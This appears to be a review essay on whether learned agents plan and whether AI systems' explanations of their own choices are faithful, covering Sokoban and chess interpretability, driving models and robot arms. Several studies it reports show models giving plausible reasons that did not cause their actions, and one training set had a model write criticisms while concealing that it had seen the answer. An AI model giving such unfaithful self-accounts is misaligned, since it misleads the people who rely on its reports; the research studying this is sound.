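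Some researchers have therefore looked at more limited abilities. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that agents able to carry out a set of basic instructions must have a partial world model covering the situations and actions those instructions involve. They work with robot arms that move blocks on a table, where a basic instruction might be to pick up the red block. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent competent at every goal is generally impossible, so an agent's behaviour determines its model precisely in some places and only loosely in others. For example, the behaviour of a robot that is excellent in corridors but has never had to use the ramp might reveal a good model of the corridors and nothing about how the robot models slipping.

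### A rule that contains a forecast

Even where the theorem applies, the robot may never make a forecast. Suppose the new hospital robot handles the engineer's goals with one rule: turn right if k is below 2, and otherwise turn left. After the first turn, it drives back to the foot of the ramp and climbs it repeatedly until it has made 25 tries. This robot has a failure rate of zero on all the either-or goals about slipping, and the engineer can extract the 8% estimate from it. But nothing in it predicts a slip or compares two outcomes. Somebody may have measured the ramp, calculated the switching point and written the 2 into the rule.

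Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model. They do not claim that the agent plans with that model, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The engineer can calculate a probability from the robot's choices, but the robot itself may be unable to state that probability or use it for anything except choosing a turn.

One could object that a short rule works only because the goals are so similar. As Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table could list an action for each one. A robot that handled them all would need a compact way to compute its choices, and predicting consequences is an obvious candidate. This argument is reasonable, but it is about size, like Ginsberg's argument against universal plans. Chapman's Blockhead showed that a small circuit can do a lot when tasks share a structure, and the proof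 needs only a modest set of goals for each probability.

The difference matters for the nurse's four questions. If the robot is capable enough and accepts the right goals, the engineer can use its policy to predict what happens on the ramp, even if the robot is purely reactive. But that prediction may not be why the robot took the corridor, and only evidence from inside the robot could show whether it was.

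The extracted model could not be used to work out what would have happened this morning either. Nayebi proves that even exact probabilities for every action are generally not enough to answer such questions, as in the example of the two hospitals with identical records.

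## Planning found inside agents that were trained only to act

To find out whether a prediction caused a robot to take the corridor, an engineer has to look inside its policy. A neural network turns its input into an action through a series of layers, each of which calculates many numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read something from the activations, such as whether the robot will later climb the ramp. A probe can show that the network holds this information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers can intervene by changing the activations and seeing whether the action changes.

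The most thorough work of this kind uses the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with four boxes and four targets on a fully visible 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that solves 97.3% of new levels. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in world model or search program. Its network has three layers with memory and makes three passes, called ticks, through all of them before each move. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

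Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it meets three criteria:

- It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

This is close to the definition of a planner used so far, and it likewise does not require a separate world model.

For the first criterion, they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if either would happen at all. Each probe was given only one layer's 32 activations for that square and had 160 parameters, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the activations. Together, their predictions form arrows that trace routes from boxes to targets, usually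 with a few mistakes.

### Routes that the agent drops

In one level, the shortest route for a box runs down through a corridor to a target. At the first tick, the probe finds this route in the agent's memory. But the box would block the corridor, so the agent could never get to the far side of the box to push it along. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaces this one. In other levels, the agent starts with routes that take two boxes to the same target, then redirects one of them.

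A log of the agent's moves cannot explain why it did not push the box down the corridor, because it never tried. The dropped route shows that the network represented this option and then abandoned it, which means the agent considered the push and rejected it rather than never considering it. If an engineer found a similar trace of the ramp in the hospital robot, they could tell the nurse that the robot had not overlooked it.

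The trace doesn't give the reason for the rejection. Bush and colleagues infer it from the layout of the level, but they also ran a more direct test. After the agent's first step, they added a wall across a route it had planned, and the agent planned a new route around the wall. In other levels, they removed a wall, which opened a shorter route. The agent switched to the shorter route in three of the five examples they show and kept to the old one in the other two. In those two cases, the agent probably didn't take the shorter route because it never considered it.

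These examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, so they do not show how often the agent drops a route. The trace also disappears within a few ticks, and the agent has no way to report it. To recover it, an engineer would have to save the activations or rerun the network on the same inputs. Rerunning works here because the trained agent always takes the action with the highest score.

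### Extra time to think

If the agent searches for a plan, more time should help it. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps of each level, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The routes in its memory became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

They also built levels with a trap. One box and target sit at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target sit at the far end. The obvious first move is to push the near box onto the near target, but this shuts the agent out of the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. In the longest corridors, the probes showed a route growing back from the far end. When the route reached the entrance, the agent's plan for the near box changed.

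An agent that looked up its actions in a table of situations would gain nothing from waiting, since the board stays the same. The results fit a search that covers a few squares per tick.

### Changing the plan

For the third criterion, Bush and colleagues used levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. It normally took the short one. They added activation patterns from the probes to its memory, marking the short route as "never" and pointing the agent towards the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table shows the success rates for 200 levels in which the agent had to walk the long way and 200 in which it had to push a box the long way:

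| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the routes help determine the agent's moves. The random patterns did surprisingly well in some layers, though results varied enormously between patterns. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can sometimes drive the agent off it. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer, where the gap is smallest.

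### How the network builds and prunes a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. They looked at its channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. Of the 96 channels, 59 store planned paths. One of them, for example, has high values wherever the agent will push a box to the right. The network builds a route roughly as follows:

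1. It activates a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Fixed connections extend these beginnings into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same connections carry these values back along a path that has run into an obstacle, which erases the path and lets another emerge.
4. Where two paths leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

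When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active when the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other.

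The connections in step 2 encode where a push moves a box, so this model-free agent has learned part of a world model, as the theorems about capable agents might suggest. Training penalised the agent for every step, and it usually prefers short routes, but the strength of a path does not reflect its length. A shorter path tends to win because its two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

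"It didn't go that way because the route was longer" would be a slightly misleading explanation, because although length affects the result, the network never calculates and compares the routes' lengths. If the routes are equally long, a small built-in bias can determine which one the agent takes. In one example, the agent pushed a box down and then right, instead of right and then down, because the connections for "down" were slightly stronger.

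It is debatable whether this agent meets the earlier definition of a planner. It predicts where pushes would lead, and alternative routes compete. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the strength of a path to an action value. But the agent has no figures that someone could read out and compare, like the hospital planner's 9 minutes and 8 minutes.

### Chess moves found and then overridden

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied only the network, which picks a move in a single pass. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

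Researchers replaced the activations for one square of the board with those from a slightly altered position, a method called activation patching. The square where the player's following move would land was unusually important. Patching it reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important unrelated square would have lowered it only to about 37%. A probe identified the following move with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe on a network with random weights reached 15%.

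The network therefore looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, so their results do not show that it rejects a move because of where that move would lead.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined moves that the same network found but did not play. They fed the activations from each layer into the part of the network that selects moves, which shows what it would have played had it stopped at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network would have played the winning move had it stopped at an earlier layer, but it played a different one. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

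The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. Probes could read the following move with up to 79% accuracy, and disrupting the look-ahead made the correct first move less likely. The network has a separate output that estimates who will win. When the researchers applied it to the positions after the two moves, it rated the rejected move higher in 97.0% of the puzzles.

Concept scores for each layer suggested that the last layers favour safe play. Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network put less emphasis on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference for safety is sometimes useful.

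If a player asks why Leela did not sacrifice its knight in one of these positions, the best-supported explanation is that a general tendency towards safe moves overrode a solution the network had already found. Sandmann and colleagues have not traced exactly how this happened. The answer that Leela didn't see the checkmate may well be false, and the answer that it expected the sacrifice to turn out worse would conflict with its own estimate.

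### Planned words

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, but it may prepare for words that come later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call this latent planning if the model's internal representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the preceding words to fit it.

One simple test for planning gives a model an unfinished sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models tested, the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Switching off the features that represent the planned word made a correct "an" less likely, and amplifying them helped models that had failed.

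Planning further ahead was rarer. The larger models could complete a rhyming couplet more than half the time, but they seldom shaped the line to lead up to the rhyme.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from earlier research that resembles a dropped route. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku activated representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". The model had represented the word it didn't choose, and the intervention showed that it could use that word.

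Nainani and colleagues gave the same line to a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, which also ended its couplet with "habit". They found no sign that it had chosen the word before reaching the end of the line. On programming tasks, the model sometimes planned and sometimes did not, even within a single answer.

Larger models do not always use the plans that probes can find in them. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models on couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they still relied on the last word of the first line.

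### Better actions that the policy passes over

Choosing a rhyme has few consequences. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to what the nurse asked about, an estimate of how well each available action would turn out. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B as agents in two tasks.

In the first task, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles. It sees only the four neighbouring squares, but its prompt includes a record of what it has already seen. The models reached the goal on 13% to 58% of maps and often went back and forth between the same squares. The researchers scored each move by the length of the shortest remaining path, treating unseen squares as free of obstacles.

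The second task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop in which the agent must buy a product that matches an instruction. The purchase earns a score between 0 and 1. To measure the value of clicking on a product, the researchers let the model continue from that click 40 times and averaged the final scores.

They then trained linear probes, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, to rank the available actions. In the grid, the probes found the right move even where an obstacle required a detour, so they were not just picking the square nearest the goal. In the shop, they ranked about 80% of pairs correctly. Luo and colleagues compared the probe's choice with the model's own preferred action in the same situations:

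| Task and model | Both right | Only probe right | Only model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

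When a model made a wrong move in the grid, the probe could identify the best move from the model's activations at least 95% of the time. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation.

The next experiments tested whether changing the activations would make the models act on these values. Pushing the activations in the direction that the probe reads had little or inconsistent effect. A second method learned how activations normally change when an action becomes more or less valuable, for example when a square on the map changes from free to blocked, and then applied the same kind of change. This moved the models towards the better action, most reliably in the later layers. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect.

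With these changes applied throughout a task, the success rate in the grid rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. Average scores in the shop rose by 0.03 to 0.09. With only 100 test maps, the two smaller improvements in the grid could be partly luck. The controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the valid move the probe rated best, which may account for some of the gain.

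Suppose the hospital robot runs on a model like these, and a probe reads 9 minutes for the ramp and 8 for the corridor. If the robot takes the ramp, its estimate clearly did not determine its choice. If it takes the corridor, the choice matches the estimate, but an engineer who gives the nurse the estimate as the reason may still be wrong. The robot could have taken the corridor out of a habit learned from the porters, while holding an accurate estimate that had no effect.

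The engineer could test this by altering the estimate so that the ramp seems faster. If the robot switches to the ramp, the estimate probably influences its choice. If it does not, the result is harder to interpret, because Luo and colleagues' first method also failed to change the models' choices consistently, but their second succeeded.

### How far the evidence goes

Critics worry that a probe may compute the answer itself. In Luo and colleagues' grid task, the map can also be read from the activations, so a probe might calculate some of the distances from it. A linear probe has little capacity to do this, and the probe's success with detours makes it less likely, but neither rules it out. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses a similar problem with a probe that reads an agent's whole plan at once, because a probe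 that predicted one move at a time could infer the later moves from the earlier ones.

A network may contain information that it doesn't use. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that probes could read the opponent's coming moves from Leela's activations, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that this information affected Leela's choice of move. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's next action in 20.7% of attempts using a probe's patterns for its movements, and in 53.2% by changing the path channels for those movements. They concluded that the probes had picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. Patching, in contrast, can miss an effect that is spread over many parts of a network.

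Probes detect only what researchers train them to detect, which matters even more when the question is about something a robot did not do. Bush and colleagues also tried to read the Sokoban agent's plan as a numbered list of moves, but those probes did only slightly better than probes given just the board. A researcher who had used only the move-list probes might have concluded that the agent had no plan. Finding a trace of the ramp would be evidence that the hospital robot considered it, but failing to find one would be weak evidence that it did not.

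*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) finds that, in language models trained to write plans, a linear probe can detect whether an action is valid. Such a probe could help identify actions the model treated as impossible.

The clearest evidence still comes from small puzzles. In Sokoban, nothing happens by chance, the whole board is visible, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a different kind of network and a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. A robot that works from camera images might represent the ramp in a form that nobody has thought to test for.

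The ramp also differs from the blocked corridor in Sokoban because it is usable and only worse on average, while the corridor traps the agent. The engineer would learn from a trace of a dropped ramp route that the robot had considered the ramp, but the trace might not contain the 10% chance of slipping or the 9 minutes.

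## Whether a machine's own account matches what made it act

Suppose the hospital adds a language model to its delivery robot so that nurses can talk to it. The robot still drives with the policy it copied from the porters. When a nurse asks why it did not take the ramp, the robot answers that loaded robots can slip on ramps. The language model could have produced that answer without any information about the policy, because plenty of ordinary text connects ramps with slipping.

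For the answer to be a faithful self-explanation, three things have to be true:

- The component that writes the answer has access to the process that chose the route. A language model that receives only the camera image and the chosen route has no more to go on than a visitor in the hallway.
- The risk of slipping influenced the choice. If an engineer lowered the robot's estimate of that risk far enough, the robot would take the ramp.
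- The answer leads to correct predictions about other cases. For example, the robot should also be less willing to use a freshly mopped corridor.

An answer can meet some of these requirements without the others. A visitor who has watched the robot for a month may predict its routes well without access to the policy. A language model with that access could report an accurate slip estimate that had no effect on the route, just as some language models represent a better move and then make a worse one. Predictions are the easiest to test because an engineer only has to run the policy on other inputs.

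People also give sincere reasons that are false, which psychologists call confabulation. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the classic paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes one of their studies in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

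Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour as a stranger would, using common beliefs about what causes such behaviour. A machine may do the same, and researchers can check this by comparing its account with an outsider's.

### Editing a car's written reasons

Some driving models write a reason before they produce a path for the car. The reason could influence the path, but the order alone does not show that it does. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four such models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5.

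They kept the camera images the same, edited the model's own text and had the model produce a new path. They used five edits:

- They deleted the text.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.
- They swapped in a decision from another scene.
- They had a language model rewrite the decision, for example from passing a truck on the right to passing it on the left.
- They contradicted the decision with a fixed template, for example by stating that the way was clear and the car need not stop.

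The researchers measured the average distance between the new path and the original one. Even a harmless rewording can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the shift that a paraphrase produced. For scale, they also blanked the cameras, which moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of that camera effect, for 799 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM and 349 from another called PhysicalAI-AV:

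| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION depend more on the presence of text than on its content. Deleting AutoVLA's reason shifted the car's path more than changing the decision in it did. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it, possibly because its planner receives an internal signal instead of the written words. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to a change of meaning. It has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1 but had extra reinforcement learning.

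These effects look small when compared with the effect of blanking the cameras, because blanking removes everything the car can see, while a car that fully obeyed a changed decision might move only a metre or two to the side. The distances also do not show whether the car did what the new text described.

Manalu and colleagues avoided both problems with a simpler test. They took the unedited outputs in which the text included a planned move to the left or right, and checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5 matched in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, both no better than chance. ORION's text included too few such moves to judge.

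AutoVLA's text is a good guide to where the car will go, even though changing its content has little effect on the path. The text and the path probably both follow from the same camera images and driving instructions, in which case the text predicts the path without causing it.

The Alpamayo result may slightly understate how well the car's announcements match its driving, because some of the announced moves are small nudges around an obstacle, and on a road that bends left, a car that nudges right can still end up on the left. But the typical endpoints of paths announced as "left" and "right" differed by only 1 centimetre for Alpamayo-1.5, and by about 7 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM, so Alpamayo-1.5's announced direction would tell a passenger almost nothing about the car's final position.

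The researchers also tested whether the text depends on the image. For every model except ORION, they found scenes where the text named an object as the reason for a manoeuvre, then used image-editing software to remove the object and its shadows and reflections from the video. They removed 425 objects in total and had the models generate new text and paths. The new text never treated a removed object as still there.

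This shows that the models do not just recite stock reasons, although leaving out a truck they cannot see is a fairly easy test. The paths did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but it produced almost the same path as before.

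### A car that revises its plan

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, gave written reasoning a more definite job. Their driving model criticises its own plan before it acts:

1. From two seconds of video and the car's recent motion, it proposes manoeuvres for the next 6.4 seconds, such as "keep speed" until a certain moment and "decelerate" after that.
2. It writes either "Action" or "Thinking". If it writes "Action", it skips to the last step.
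3. If it writes "Thinking", it produces a short paragraph about what is wrong with the proposed manoeuvres.
4. It writes a corrected list of manoeuvres.
5. It produces the path.

In one scene, the model first planned to keep the car in its lane behind a slow van, beside construction barriers. After the reasoning step, it planned to accelerate and move left early. A passenger who asked why the car had not stayed behind the van could read both the first plan and a reason for abandoning it, which is more than most reactive policies can provide.

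The model first learned to drive from 80,000 hours of human driving in 25 countries. For 3,000 of those hours, a program also labelled the manoeuvres by analysing the path that the human had driven. The examples of self-criticism came from a separate procedure:

1. The researchers ran an earlier version of the model twice on each scene, once with its own manoeuvres and once with the human driver's.
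2. They kept scenes where the human's manoeuvres led to a clearly better path, because there the choice of manoeuvre was at fault.
3. They gave a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the video, the faulty plan and the human's plan, and had it explain in at most 80 words why the faulty plan was worse.

This produced about 200,000 examples. The instructions forbade the larger model to mention or hint that it had seen the human's plan.

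The finished model's error was 17.6% lower than that of a model that produced only paths, and its collision rate fell from 2.4% to 1.9%. To find out how much of the improvement came from the reasoning, one has to look at the other versions that the researchers tested. Each version produced six possible paths per scene, and the table shows their distance in metres from the human's path:

| Version | Best of six paths | Average of six paths |
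|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.928 | 1.828 |
| Manoeuvres, then path | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| Same, retrained on the difficult scenes without written reasoning | 0.791 | 1.504 |
| Counterfactual VLA, reasoning switched off | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| Counterfactual VLA, reasoning when it chooses to | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| Counterfactual VLA, always reasoning | 0.932 | 2.114 |

With the reasoning switched off, the model kept about two thirds of its improvement in the best path over the version that only lists manoeuvres. A model retrained on the same difficult scenes without any written reasoning did nearly as well. The reasoning, which the model used in 15% of scenes, accounts for the remaining third. It improved the best path but made the average path slightly worse, perhaps because revising some plans makes the six paths more varied, so one of them is more likely to be close to the human's.

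When the researchers forced the model to reason in every scene, it made good plans worse. Almost all the reasoning examples it learned from were followed by a correction, so it may have learned to change the plan whenever it reasoned. Some of the corrections it made without being forced to reason were also mistaken. On a straight road, it moved left because that lane looked less congested, while the human driver stayed in lane. At a junction, it planned to wait for the full 6.4 seconds because of a red light, when the human driver was waiting only for a car that had cut in.

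Peng and colleagues describe the reasoning step as simulating potential outcomes. The model writes about the consequences of one plan and then replaces it with another, but it doesn't predict where the new plan leads or compare the two, so the step falls short of planning as defined here. The training data also don't record what the faulty plans would have led to, because nobody drove them. The larger model wrote its criticisms by working backwards from the right answer, and the driving model learned to write similar ones without seeing that answer.

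This makes the reasoning look like learned commentary, but commentary can still influence the next plan. The damage from forced reasoning shows that the reasoning step changes what the car does, but not that the content of the paragraph matters. The word "Thinking" alone might be enough to trigger a change. An engineer could test this by editing the paragraph, as Manalu and colleagues edited their models' reasons. If the model planned the same lane change after a paragraph about a pedestrian as after one about a slow van, the paragraph's content would not be the reason for the lane change.

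### Acting from visual habit

A robot that has just carried out an instruction may not have acted because someone told it to, even though that is the obvious explanation. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three vision-language-action models that control a simulated robot arm. The models had trained on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks in which a given scene usually comes with a particular job.

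The researchers created a benchmark called LIBERO-CF by keeping the scenes and writing 50 new instructions for them. All were possible to carry out, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background in training. The models mostly did the old task anyway:

| Model | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
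| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The arm was usually reaching for the wrong object, not just handling the right one clumsily. It touched the object named in the new instruction in only 5% to 31% of attempts. In one group of tasks, removing the object that the arm had learned to handle in that scene raised the average success rate on the new instructions from 20% to 40%.

Fang and colleagues also ran the original tasks with no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of them, compared with 97.1% with the instruction, and π0.5 completed 51.7%, compared with 96.9%. The instruction was therefore probably not needed in many successful trials, and if the arm had cited it to explain its action, the explanation would have been plausible but mistaken. An observer would not notice the mistake, because the arm did what the person had asked.

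The exception was a group of tasks that all used the same scene, so only the instruction showed which task to do. Without the instruction, the models succeeded at most 10.2% of the time. They had learned to use language where nothing else in the training data identified the task.

This suggests a way to measure how much an instruction contributes, by comparing the robot's movement with and without it. Fang and colleagues use the difference to correct the robot:

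new action = action without instruction + ω × (action with instruction − action without instruction)

A value of ω above 1 exaggerates the effect of the instruction. The best version used a separate model, trained only on images and actions, to supply the action without an instruction. It raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced its completion of the old ones from 60.9% to 36.2%, so π0.5 still did the old task more often than the one it was instructed to do.

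### Asking a model what would change its answer

An engineer can find an input counterfactual for a policy by running it on altered inputs. It would be easier if the machine could state what would have changed its choice, and language models readily produce such statements when asked.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, checked such statements against the models' actual behaviour. They gave seven language models simple decisions, such as whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They had each model judge every possible combination of these features, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse its answer. They then asked the model to alter the description so that it would have answered differently, and tested the altered description in a fresh conversation.

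Without further instructions, the models nearly always proposed a change that worked, but it was usually far too large. Only 2.9% of the proposed changes were the smallest possible. To make a house expensive enough, OpenAI's o3 gave it the maximum size and number of rooms and floors in 46% of cases. Similarly, a robot might tell the nurse that it would have taken the ramp if the ramp had been completely dry and the tray empty, even if a slightly drier ramp would have been enough.

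When asked for the smallest change, the models often proposed changes that were too small to work. On an income-prediction task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, 14.9% of the proposals were exactly right, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

In one model, 91% of the changes that had failed still failed under all of 50 rewordings of the question, so the errors did not come from unstable answers. o3 could always pick the nearest of four options, so poor arithmetic did not cause all of the errors either. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of one model's written reasoning and found no attempt to predict the model's own answer. The samples described the decision as though another system had made it. Instructing the model to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

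*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports similar failures in a wider range of tasks. In one example, a model had to revise a maths problem so that the answer would be 25, but the correct answer to its new problem was 22.

Larger models seem to do better on some of these tests. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a film review or a pair of sentences just enough to change their own classification of the text. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

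This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may appear, because anyone who can read can turn a negative review into a positive one without knowing how a particular model classifies reviews. Kalyvas and colleagues also could not check whether a smaller edit would have been enough, because there are too many possible texts to try.

Asking the models to identify the main evidence for their answer and then edit that evidence made the edits smaller and closer to what people considered important. But these edits changed the models' answers less often, so the explanations were less faithful even though they looked better.

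### Comparing a model with an outsider

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic than the house-price study, which has the same first author. It measures how much a model's explanations help predict its answers, using 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two features. A model judged the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation.

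Suppose the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it. The explanation has then removed a third of the error, or 10 of the 30 percentage points. For the 18 models, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the error. Even perfectly faithful explanations would not have removed all of it, because a model does not always give the same answer twice. This random variation explains less than half of the remaining error for the two models that the researchers checked.

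Between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

To test whether the models had any special insight into themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The stocking study suggests the same kind of comparison with a stranger. In every model family, the models' own explanations removed more of the error than the replacements did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But the replacements were about nine tenths as useful, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

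*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes the privileged access hypothesis, the idea that a model can draw on internal information unavailable to an outsider. The survey also cites a negative result. Models were no better at estimating their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words, than at estimating that of other models.

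### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training does not reward a model for describing itself correctly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried adding that reward. In one experiment, they gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded how its answer changed when they removed the hint. They trained a copy of Qwen to predict these results. In another experiment, while Qwen completed a sentence about one city, they replaced some of Qwen's activations with activations from a sentence about another city. The copy had to predict the effect on the answer.

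For comparison, they trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same records of Qwen's behaviour. The table shows how often each explainer was completely right:

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made a large difference, and the copy of Qwen learned more from it than the outside model did. This is the strongest evidence here for privileged access. But the trained copy was explaining the original, unchanged Qwen, not itself.

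The advantage also extends to closely related models. In a third experiment, explainers described what features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Two slightly different versions of the model did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself on features from the same source as the training data. The advantage may therefore come from having similar internals, which make the activations easier to interpret.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied a much wider range of behaviour and reached a different result. They built a program that looks for odd responses to real users' requests and tests possible causes by editing the request. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts because it was misled by the names of two parameters, "max" and "min". When the program renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only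 once in 30 attempts.

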